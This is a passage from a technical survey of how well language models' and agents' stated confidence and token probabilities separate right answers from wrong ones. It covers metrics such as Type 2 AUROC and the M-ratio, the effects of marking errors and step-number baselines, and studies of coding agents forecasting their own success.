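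| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Type 2 AUROC, TriviaQA | Meta-I2r, TriviaQA | Meta-I2r, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I2r is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0 on Natural Questions. Even −0.80 is weak evidence with only four models, because one in six of the 24 possible orderings gives a correlation at least that negative. Mistral's meta-I2r on Natural Questions is lower than Gemma-2's, although Cacioli describes Gemma-2 as the least informative model on both sets of questions.

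Other findings still held. Confidence was least informative about science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature made every model less accurate but barely changed meta-I2r for three of them. Meta-I2r also matched how much accuracy each model gained by answering only the half of the questions on which it was most confident. Llama-3-8B-Base gained 26 points, going from 47.8% correct to 74.0%. Gemma-2 gained 17 points but still scored higher, at 80.1%, because it was more accurate to begin with.

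These values are not final either. In a further check, people judged that 18.4% of the answers the repaired program still rejected were correct. This share varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

### How marking errors look like overconfidence

A marking program that marks correct answers as wrong can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Agent A always reports 80% confidence and succeeds 80% of the time. If the program misses 26% of its successes, the measured success rate is 59%. If the program misses 53%, the measured rate is 38%. A researcher would conclude that the agent was badly overconfident, and might then train it to be underconfident.

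Marking errors also affect sensitivity. Suppose Agent B takes 100 actions and, as before, reports 90% on its 80 successes and 70% on its 20 failures. If the program wrongly marks a quarter of the successes as failures, there are now 40 recorded failures, half of them with 90% confidence. The Type 2 AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75, although the agent hasn't changed.

Faulty marks can also inflate AUROC. Mistral's was 0.855 with the faulty marks and 0.792 with the corrected ones. One possible reason is that the program tended to mark long answers wrong. If the model also gave those answers lower average token probabilities, its confidence scores partly predicted the program's mistakes.

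Papers that rely on the M-ratio are still in circulation. Cacioli's own follow-up from April, *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), builds on the earlier M-ratio framework, and *Metacognition in LLMs* places meta-d′ and the M-ratio in its highest tier of measures. Readers also have to check what a paper means by "meta-d′". Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, define it as

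z(Type 2 hit rate) − z(Type 2 false-alarm rate)

This is the "Type 2 d′" that Barrett and colleagues found to depend heavily on the observer's criteria. Ruth's is 1.3, although her meta-d′ is 2. Dai and Wang also calculate d′ by splitting the confidence reports at a threshold. Their M-ratios, which range from 0.62 to 0.92 for six models on the usual 0–100 scale, are therefore not comparable with those of Servajean and Servajean.

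### Confidence that only counts steps

The Type 2 AUROC doesn't require a choice between two options, so it works for any action with a known outcome, but it can be misleadingly high in agent data.

Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence at its first step and five percentage points less at each later step, whatever happens. It attempts a task twice, and one attempt succeeds after 3 steps while the other fails after 10. If we compare every step of the successful attempt with every step of the failed one, the step from the successful attempt has the higher confidence in most pairs, and the AUROC is 0.85. But the agent's reports don't depend on how well an attempt is going. The AUROC is high only because confidence falls with each step and the failed attempt ran longer.

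Hathidara describes three reasons why a step in a successful attempt might get higher confidence than a step in a failed one. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the two steps may come at different points in their attempts. Four versions of the AUROC separate these reasons. The pooled version compares any step of a success with any step of a failure. The between-task version replaces each report with the agent's average confidence on that task, so only differences between tasks can raise the score. The within-task version compares steps from successes and failures at the same task, which removes the effect of task difficulty. The depth-matched version also requires the two steps to have the same step number, so an agent whose confidence depends only on the step number scores exactly 0.5.

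Hathidara applied all four to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 ALFWorld tasks. The last column replaces the agent's confidence with a rule that favors earlier steps.

| Comparison, all steps | Agent's stated confidence | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.740 | 0.817 |
| Between-task | 0.884 | not reported |
| Within-task | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Depth-matched within-task | 0.633 | 0.5 |

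The agent's confidence has a pooled AUROC of 0.740, lower than the 0.817 from counting steps. The depth-matched value of 0.633 (95% interval 0.565 to 0.715) is better evidence that the agent has some sense of how an attempt is going. It is much lower than the between-task value, so this agent's confidence mainly ranks tasks. That may be enough for a developer deciding which patches to read first, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two attempts at the same bug to keep.

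Looking only at early steps also removes the effect of step number. Over the first three steps, the step-number rule's AUROC falls to 0.499, while the agent's pooled AUROC is 0.689. The agent's within-task AUROC is 0.606, with a wide interval of 0.515 to 0.696. The interval is wide because a task can contribute only if the agent both succeeds and fails at it, and only 20 of the 128 tasks met that condition.

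Hathidara also built a predictor from step number and output length. On recorded attempts, its AUROC was 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in the text game TextWorld and 0.80 in the simulated shop WebShop. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, it did better than the agent's stated confidence, even after training had made that confidence more informative.

Missing reports can distort the comparison too. Hathidara counted a missing or garbled report as 50%. With this rule, the untrained agent's AUROC on the recorded ALFWorld attempts was 0.517, close to chance. On the steps where the agent gave a number, it was 0.610. The lower figure is the right one for someone who needs a report at every step, but it reflects both poor self-assessment and failure to follow the format.

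### Why calibrated steps don't add up

Multiplying an agent's confidence in each necessary step gives the right confidence for the whole task only if the steps succeed or fail independently. For example, an agent that is 90% sure of each of two independent steps should be 81% sure that both will succeed.

Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with a coin, which we can turn into a coding task. An agent has to edit two files, and it doesn't know which of two conventions each file follows. It guesses once and applies the guess to both. Each edit has a 50% chance of being right, and the agent reports 50% for each, so it is perfectly calibrated on steps. Multiplying the two reports gives a 25% chance that both edits are right. But with these same reports, the true chance is 50% if the files follow the same convention, because the edits are right or wrong together, and 0% if they follow opposite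 conventions, because one edit always fails.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the missing quantity is the correlation ρ between their outcomes:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each succeed 50% of the time, the probability that both succeed is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 when their outcomes have a correlation of 1, and 0 when the correlation is −1. For tasks with more than two steps, the success rates and the correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds.

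Lin and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld for up to 50 steps. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicts that 49% of attempts would have no wrong step by then, but 62% had none. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. Multiplication is too pessimistic because mistakes cluster in the same attempts.

In practice, overconfidence about the steps can outweigh this. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four separate questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The model's ECE on single questions was between 0.16 and 0.20. When they multiplied its four confidence reports to get a confidence for the whole chain, the ECE was between 0.36 and 0.53.

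Labeling a step as wrong also doesn't show whether the mistake caused the attempt to fail. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both reported about 85% confidence, on average, in their first wrong step. In roughly six out of ten of those attempts, the agent later got back to a point where the remaining plan was as short as it had been before the mistake. At most one in ten of them went on to succeed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps the agents had used up recovering.

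One could define a step as successful if the task can still succeed after it. This would remove the second half of the counterexample. If the two files follow opposite conventions and the agent edits the first one correctly, that step now counts as a failure because the second edit is bound to be wrong. But nobody can observe during the attempt whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the original problem again.

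### Stated confidence against the step number

A simpler method is to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, and to compare its reports with the final outcomes. Lin and colleagues did this and compared the reports with a baseline that used only the step number. They used ALFWorld and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles, with a limit of six steps. A lower Brier score is better.

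| Agent and task | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Brier, stated confidence | Brier, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

The HotpotQA result is best treated as a tie, because neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In ALFWorld, the step number is clearly the better predictor. Successful attempts finish early, so an attempt still running at step 45 has probably failed. Yet the Llama agent's average forecast rose from around 60% over the first ten steps to more than 80% over the last ten, which is why its AUROC is well below 0.5.

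Lin and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the HotpotQA questions. The model took only 2.7 steps on average, so the step number carried almost no information, and stated confidence ranked attempts significantly better than the step number did. But the model was overconfident at every step. Whether stated confidence adds information beyond the step number seems to depend on the task, and a good result on short tasks does not reliably predict results on long ones.

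In all four runs, the forecasts became more overconfident towards the end. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts in ALFWorld were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. These errors cancel in an average over all steps, so Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the signed gap between confidence and success for each stage.

Recalibration can lower the calibration error without solving the underlying problem. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, fitting one correction to all steps reduced the error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged. For the Llama agent, the same method brought the error below 0.001 by replacing nearly every report with the overall success rate. Like Agent A's reports, the corrected reports barely distinguished successes from failures.

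### A protocol for testing an agent

If the developer wants to find out whether her coding agent's confidence is worth using, she should define success before she looks at any confidence reports. Automated tests can mark most of the patches, but people should also mark a sample without seeing the test results or the agent's confidence. The sample has to include patches that the tests rejected, because Cacioli's marking program went wrong on items it rejected. If she wants to compare models, she needs a sample from each one.

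Such checks regularly find problems. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark for metacognitive calibration, one author checked 420 items with the automated marks hidden and disagreed with those marks on 42. Rabanser and colleagues found faulty labels in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Human markers are not a perfect standard, though. When five people marked the same 600 items for *MIRROR*, they all agreed on 85.5%.

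She should also run the agent several times on each bug, because within-task comparisons need both a success and a failure. If the agent solves a bug with probability p, the chance that G independent attempts include both outcomes is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

In six attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success and one failure is 97% for a bug that the agent solves half the time, but only 26% for one that it solves one time in twenty. In Hathidara's WebShop test, the agent succeeded in only 1% to 2% of attempts, so only two or three tasks had both outcomes. Bugs of middling difficulty are the most useful for this purpose, but measuring how the agent does on ordinary work also requires easy and hard ones.

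A hundred bugs with six attempts of 30 steps each make 18,000 confidence reports, but these aren't independent, because all the reports from one attempt share an outcome and all the attempts at one bug share its difficulty. To get a margin of error that accounts for this, she can draw 100 bugs at random from her list, allowing repeats, keep every attempt and step for each, and recalculate the AUROC. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Drawing single steps instead would usually make the interval much too narrow. If she has fitted a recalibration or a baseline, she has to refit it in every round. Refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the fitted predictors that Lin and colleagues compared on HotpotQA.

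Then she needs simple baselines to compare with the agent's confidence. One is a constant report equal to the overall success rate, like Agent A's. Step number and output length are stronger baselines. A baseline may use only what she would know at that point in the attempt, which rules out the attempt's total length. On HotpotQA, adding the total length raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but only because attempts that reached the step limit had usually failed.

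The evaluator shouldn't act on the confidence reports during the test. If she stops an attempt because the agent reported low confidence, she won't learn whether it would have succeeded, and her record will contain outcomes only for the cases in which the agent was confident.

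## Do stated confidence and token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones?

A coding agent's record is hard to analyse because its steps depend on each other and the outcome is known late. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving a model one question at a time and marking each answer. Most of the evidence about confidence reports comes from experiments like this. They are also the easiest test, so a model whose confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones on single questions is unlikely to do so over a forty-step task.

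### Five ways to get a confidence report

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, typically by prompting for a best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes two variations. In one, the model lists two candidate answers with a probability for each. In the other, it assigns probabilities that add up to 1 across several candidates, so giving one answer 95% leaves only 5% for the rest. Any model that produces text can supply these numbers, and doing so takes only a few extra tokens.

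A researcher who can see the token probabilities can average them instead. For an answer made of L tokens:

average log-probability = (1/L) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | all earlier text)

Dividing by L stops long answers from scoring lower simply because they are long. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, but the average log probability converts back to 0.71 per token. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) treats this average as the counterpart of the evidence x that a person gets from a striped patch. The model computes these probabilities as it answers, so using them takes almost no extra computation, but many companies don't release them.

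Kadavath and colleagues' method asks a model whether its own answer is true or false. It needs token probabilities and one more short request. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as "True" and "TRUE", because a model treats them as different tokens. On a set of school science questions, the small model Phi-2 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.064 with this check and 0.134 with the average log-probability. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 0.339 and 0.383, so that model was still badly calibrated when it checked its own answers.

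Another option is to ask the same question several times and count how often the most common answer appears. This works with any model, but each extra sample requires generating another full answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares agreement with stated confidence on three mathematics tasks. With the most samples tested, the average Type 2 AUROC was 0.794 for agreement and 0.814 for stated confidence. Combining them gave 0.842 with the fewest samples tested, so the two measures seem to carry partly different information.

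The last method needs access to the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A researcher records the activations for many answers with known outcomes, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict which answers are right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe and the forecasting model's stated confidence had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76. The probe's ECE was lower, at 0.044 compared with 0.093, partly because forecasts that the model stated at 93% were right only 70% of the time. The probe therefore improved calibration but barely changed how well right answers were separated from wrong ones, much as rescaling did for Agent B.

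| Confidence report | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | Text only | A few tokens |
| Average log-probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short request |
| Agreement across samples | Text only | Several full answers |
| Probe | Activations, plus past answers with known outcomes | Almost none after training |

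The differences between methods can be large. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several of them on 1,000 trivia questions with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. The model's stated confidence was at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.554. A measure of the spread of probabilities for the response's first token reached 0.701. Six probes at different layers and positions ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. The paper also reports 0.999 for agreement across ten samples, but this figure comes from counting how many samples were correct, which requires the answer key, so the measure can't be used as a confidence report.

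### Three models on two-way decisions

Trivia questions have no d′, so they can't be used to measure how much of the available evidence a model uses when it rates its confidence. The three two-way tasks described earlier do have a d′, and Servajean and Servajean used them to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They presented each sentence in a new conversation, and the model gave an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

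| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
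| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

Every M-ratio is above 0.5 and reliably below 1. All three models' confidence ratings therefore contained information about their errors, but less than an ideal observer with the same d′ would have provided.

GPT-5's AUROC falls from 0.874 on the positive-or-negative task to 0.726 on the speech-or-writing task, but its M-ratio barely changes, so the drop reflects a harder task rather than a loss of self-knowledge. Across all nine combinations, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. Mistral's M-ratio, by contrast, falls from 0.90 on the first task to 0.77 and 0.69 on the others, so its confidence reflects less of the evidence on some tasks.

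On the deleted-word task, the AUROCs for DeepSeek and Mistral are so close to 0.5 that their ratings would hardly help in choosing which answers to check. Their M-ratios of about 0.7 seem to conflict with this. One cause of the low AUROCs is a low d′, which limits the AUROC of even an ideal observer. The models also made little use of the scale outside the positive-or-negative task, and Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings on the deleted-word task. As with Ruth, an AUROC based on so few levels depends on how readily the observer says "high".

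The M-ratios may be too high because the experiment pools sentences of varying difficulty, which Rahnev warns against.

### Moving the criterion when a mistake is costly

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether a model changes its answers when one kind of mistake has serious consequences. They repeated the tasks with prompts that described one of the two answers as high-risk, and measured how far the criterion c moved. An observer who takes the risk into account should give the high-risk answer only when the evidence for it is strong.

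All three models generally did this, but to very different degrees. GPT-5's criterion moved by 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations between a warning about one answer and a warning about the other. DeepSeek's and Mistral's moved by 0.2 to 0.7, and in two cases a warning made no significant difference.

On the speech-or-writing task, warning GPT-5 that one answer was risky moved its criterion from −0.13 to −1.21. If d′ stayed at 2.3, the model would have given that answer for about 1% of the sentences where it was wrong, instead of 10%, but also for only 48% of the sentences where it was right, instead of 85%. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is, and the experiment tested only whether the criterion moved in the right direction.

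In some of GPT-5's comparisons, d′ also changed by 18% to 41%, which would not happen if the warning moved only the criterion. GPT-5 ran with reasoning on and DeepSeek with it off, and Servajean and Servajean don't report the setting for Mistral. So we can't tell whether GPT-5's larger shifts come from reasoning or from some other difference between the models.

### Most answers get one of three numbers

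Models use few of the 101 values on a confidence scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang asked six models questions from three sets: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Each model used only 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its reports. GPT-5.2 reported a confidence of 95 on 42.1% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

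Bunching limits sensitivity because no measure can separate two answers that have the same report. The effect is strongest at the top of the scale, where a wrong answer can tie with a right one but never rank above it or below it on any finer ground. Suppose that a share s of a model's right answers and a share f of its wrong answers get 100%. Even if the model orders all its other answers perfectly,

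Type 2 AUROC ≤ 1 − f × (1 − s/2)

On TruthfulQA, Gemini stated a confidence of 100 on 69.8% of the questions. It was right on 75% of those and 70% of all questions, so 75% of its right answers and 58% of its wrong ones got a 100. Its AUROC therefore can't be higher than 0.64. The limits for GSM8K and MMLU are 0.63 and 0.58.

But Dai and Wang report an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, so some of their published figures must be wrong. The bunching is easier to believe, because other researchers have found it too. In Cacioli's experiment, Gemma 3 4B reported confidence at the top of the scale 97.7% of the time. In one of Kumaran's experiments (described below), a larger Gemma model gave its confidence as 100 in more than 98% of cases.

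Models seem to prefer round numbers for their own sake. When Dai and Wang asked for confidence from 0 to 73, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five. With a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21.2% of a model's reports fell clearly outside the range. With a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' reports stayed near the top instead of spreading across the scale.

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. Compared with the usual scale, it raised their M-ratio by 0.03 to 0.08 for all seven models in this comparison, while a scale from 0 to 5 gave every model its lowest Type 2 d′. These results call for caution because their "meta-d′" is really Type 2 d′, which they calculate by counting reports above a fixed cut, such as 90% of the scale. A model that habitually writes 90 out of 100 is not above that cut, but it would be if it wrote 19 out of 20 instead. The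 score can therefore change even if the model separates its right and wrong answers no better.

The 0–20 scale also lowered the ECE, but most of this improvement depends on how the answers are binned. GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. The scale is easy to try, but the evidence that it makes confidence more informative is weak.

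Someone with access to token probabilities can break the ties directly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that looks at the probabilities of all ten digits at the point where the model is about to write the digit after "0.", and averages them:

confidence = Σ_d P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If a model gives the digit 9 a probability of 60% and the digit 8 a probability of 40%, the result is 0.91. If it gives 9 a probability of 95% and 8 a probability of 5%, the result is 0.945. In both cases, the model is most likely to write 9.

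### The same answers under different prompts

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) reports that token probabilities were better, at least for less common questions, but it limited stated confidence to two options, confident or not confident.

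Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a reason why such studies disagree. They tested five open models on four question sets, giving 20 combinations. For each question, they held fixed the model's answer, its stated confidence and whether the answer was marked correct, then calculated the probability of that same answer after different prompts.

| Confidence report | Average Type 2 AUROC |
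|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than token probabilities do if the researcher calculates the probabilities after the bare question, but worse if the researcher uses the original prompt. The AUROC of the token probabilities was higher with the original prompt in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, changing the prompt clearly reversed which signal was better. Kim and Kang found similar shifts in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

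Most of the difference came from the instruction in the prompt. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to put token probabilities slightly ahead of stated confidence, by 0.019 in AUROC. The instruction probably matters because a model would normally answer a bare question with a full sentence. The probability of a one-word answer then depends much more on whether the model would have been so brief than on whether it would have named the right person or place. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

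If the harness records token probabilities as the agent acts, they are computed with the original prompt. This is better than using a model to score another system's actions, where Kim and Kang warn that a threshold set on the model's own answers will not carry over.

Stated confidence also depends on details that have nothing to do with correctness. Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers to rate and didn't say where they came from. On average, the right answer got only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. Both answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. Replacing an accepted form of a trivia answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's.

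### How instruction tuning and reasoning change the comparison

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two signals on multiple-choice questions, where the answer's wording matters less because the model only picks a letter. In four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for written confidence numbers. Verbal labels such as "almost certain" did no better than the written numbers.

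The result changes for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in four of the seven comparisons where Kumaran could obtain token probabilities. Once a model's working has concluded that the answer is C, the letter C will usually have a high probability whether or not the conclusion is right. The model's uncertainty is spread over the working, so no single token probability captures it.

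This advantage seems to depend on the questions requiring some reasoning. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary instruction-tuned ones on short factual questions, perhaps because such questions require little reasoning.

Even when a model reasons, token probabilities can be the better choice if false alarms must be very rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared them with stated confidence on classification tasks such as detecting unsafe text and hallucinations. It found that reasoning improved stated confidence, but token probabilities were still more effective. Bunching in stated confidence would produce this result. If a model gives 5% of harmless cases its highest confidence that they are harmful, any threshold that flags some cases will have a false-alarm rate of at least 5%.

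Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems mainly to raise stated confidence. In Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was no higher than 52% on any set of questions before this training, and 88% after. Instruction tuning may have less effect on how well token probabilities rank answers. In Cacioli's corrected trivia results, Llama-3-8B had almost the same AUROC with and without it. But instruction tuning does make those probabilities more sensitive to the prompt. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt had less effect in the untuned versions of their five models.

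### Where the written number comes from

The confidence a model states could just be a rounded version of its token probabilities. It would then resemble Ruth's confidence, which is based on exactly the evidence behind her answer. Or the model could evaluate its answer separately, like the "rater" in Dayan's account, which has some evidence that the "actor" lacks.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examined activations inside Gemma 3 27B to test whether the model works out its confidence only when asked. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes each token using only the text up to that point, so at the line break it can't use the request. If it works out its confidence only on request, the activations at the line break shouldn't affect its rating.

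Replacing the activations at the line break in a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence question lowered the stated confidence. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions didn't have this effect, so the drop wasn't just the result of disturbing the network.

The team then prevented the model from looking back at certain tokens when it was about to write the rating. Blocking the question and the answer had no more effect than blocking an irrelevant token. In a shortened prompt, blocking the line break changed the rating in up to 21% of cases, about twice as often as blocking the irrelevant token did. The model therefore seems to form a confidence estimate as soon as it has answered, store it, and retrieve it when asked. This is probably not the only way it produces the rating, because blocking the line break left the rating unchanged in at least 79% of cases.

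The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained only 10%, so the stored estimate was not a copy of those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of its answer. On the same trivia questions, however, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

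Miao and Ungar argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence as a number. They had three small models answer each question 50 times to measure how often each model got it right. A probe predicted this success rate fairly well from activations recorded before the model began to answer. Another probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04).

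Accuracy and stated confidence can be correlated even if their directions are perpendicular, because activations may tend to change along both directions at once. Miao and Ungar also compared larger sets of directions and found them nearly as far apart as random ones, but that result doesn't rule out a correlation either.

Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship reverses when one prompt asks for both a rating and a solution. The cosine similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions, measured in a slightly different way, was 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the reasoning itself can't have caused the reversal, because the combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything.

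Kumaran's later experiment suggests that verbal confidence may partly reflect how willing a model is to give its answer, as well as how likely the answer is to be right. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate step that the first prompt didn't mention, it then chose between giving this answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In the models without reasoning, verbal confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

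The gap could arise because the model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below some threshold. Confidence would then predict that choice very well even if it contained only noisy evidence about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49. When he instead removed stated confidence from the token probabilities, the remainder still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.69.

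He concludes that stated confidence partly measures how willing a model is to stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The argument is strongest for models without reasoning, because it depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the evidence. Still, stated confidence predicted the choice better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests on reasoning models.

Kumaran tested answers to questions, not actions. If the same is true of agents, the developer may already know part of what a 90% confidence report on a patch conveys, because the agent submitted the patch.

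## Do agents know whether they will complete a task?

An agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task, while it works, or after it finishes. An estimate in advance would help the developer choose which bugs to give the agent. One made partway through would help her stop an attempt that was going wrong, and one made after the patch is finished would help her decide whether to read it before merging. Researchers have tested all three and agree that agents usually expect to succeed far more often than they do. But the AUROCs they report range from about 0.5, which would make confidence useless for these decisions, to more than 0.9.

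### Forecasts before any code exists

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark in a single attempt. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem yet, and warned that failing after predicting success would have serious consequences. The models then attempted the problems in a separate step. The researchers turned reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning instead of forecasting whether it would succeed.

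Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking problems by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models did not generally predict their own success better. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to have higher AUROCs, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models ranked the problems less well than several Llama and GPT models.

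### What overconfidence costs

In a second experiment, each model played a contractor who was offered nine programming jobs, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model stated its chance of success and its decision together, and was told the result of every job it accepted. This history stayed in the prompt, which also advised the model to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

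Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They ran 512 games, one for each possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable jobs, so half the jobs were solvable overall. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per job offered. In general:

average profit per job = ½ × (share of solvable jobs accepted − share of unsolvable jobs accepted)

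Profit therefore depends on where a model sets its confidence threshold as well as on how well it distinguishes solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. Suppose its confidence scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of job, with an AUROC of 0.70. If it accepts 95% of the solvable jobs, it also accepts 82% of the unsolvable ones and earns about 7 cents per job. With the same AUROC but a threshold midway between the curves, it accepts 64% of the solvable jobs and 36% of the unsolvable ones and earns about 14 cents per job.

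Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve with experience, but by the fifth job it was accepting only about half of the jobs it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it barely changed how many jobs it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth job, mainly because they declined more work. Even then, every model's average forecast was above 50%.

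The models' decisions did fit their stated forecasts. Barkan and colleagues looked for the confidence threshold that best divided accepted jobs from declined ones, with a separate threshold for each level of earnings so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They also give an estimate of how much each model dislikes losing money. At the threshold p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having earned w dollars, then

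p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1. If a model has earned nothing so far and accepts only jobs it is more than 80% confident of completing, then u(−1) is −0.8/0.2, or −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, which is why a small drop in confidence could make a model decline many more jobs.

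This calculation assumes the stated probabilities are accurate, but the experiment gives a reason to doubt them. If a model succeeds on only half of the jobs it rates at 80%, then 80% is the right threshold even for a risk-neutral contractor. Some of the model's apparent caution could be an allowance for its exaggerated estimates.

### Reviewing a finished patch

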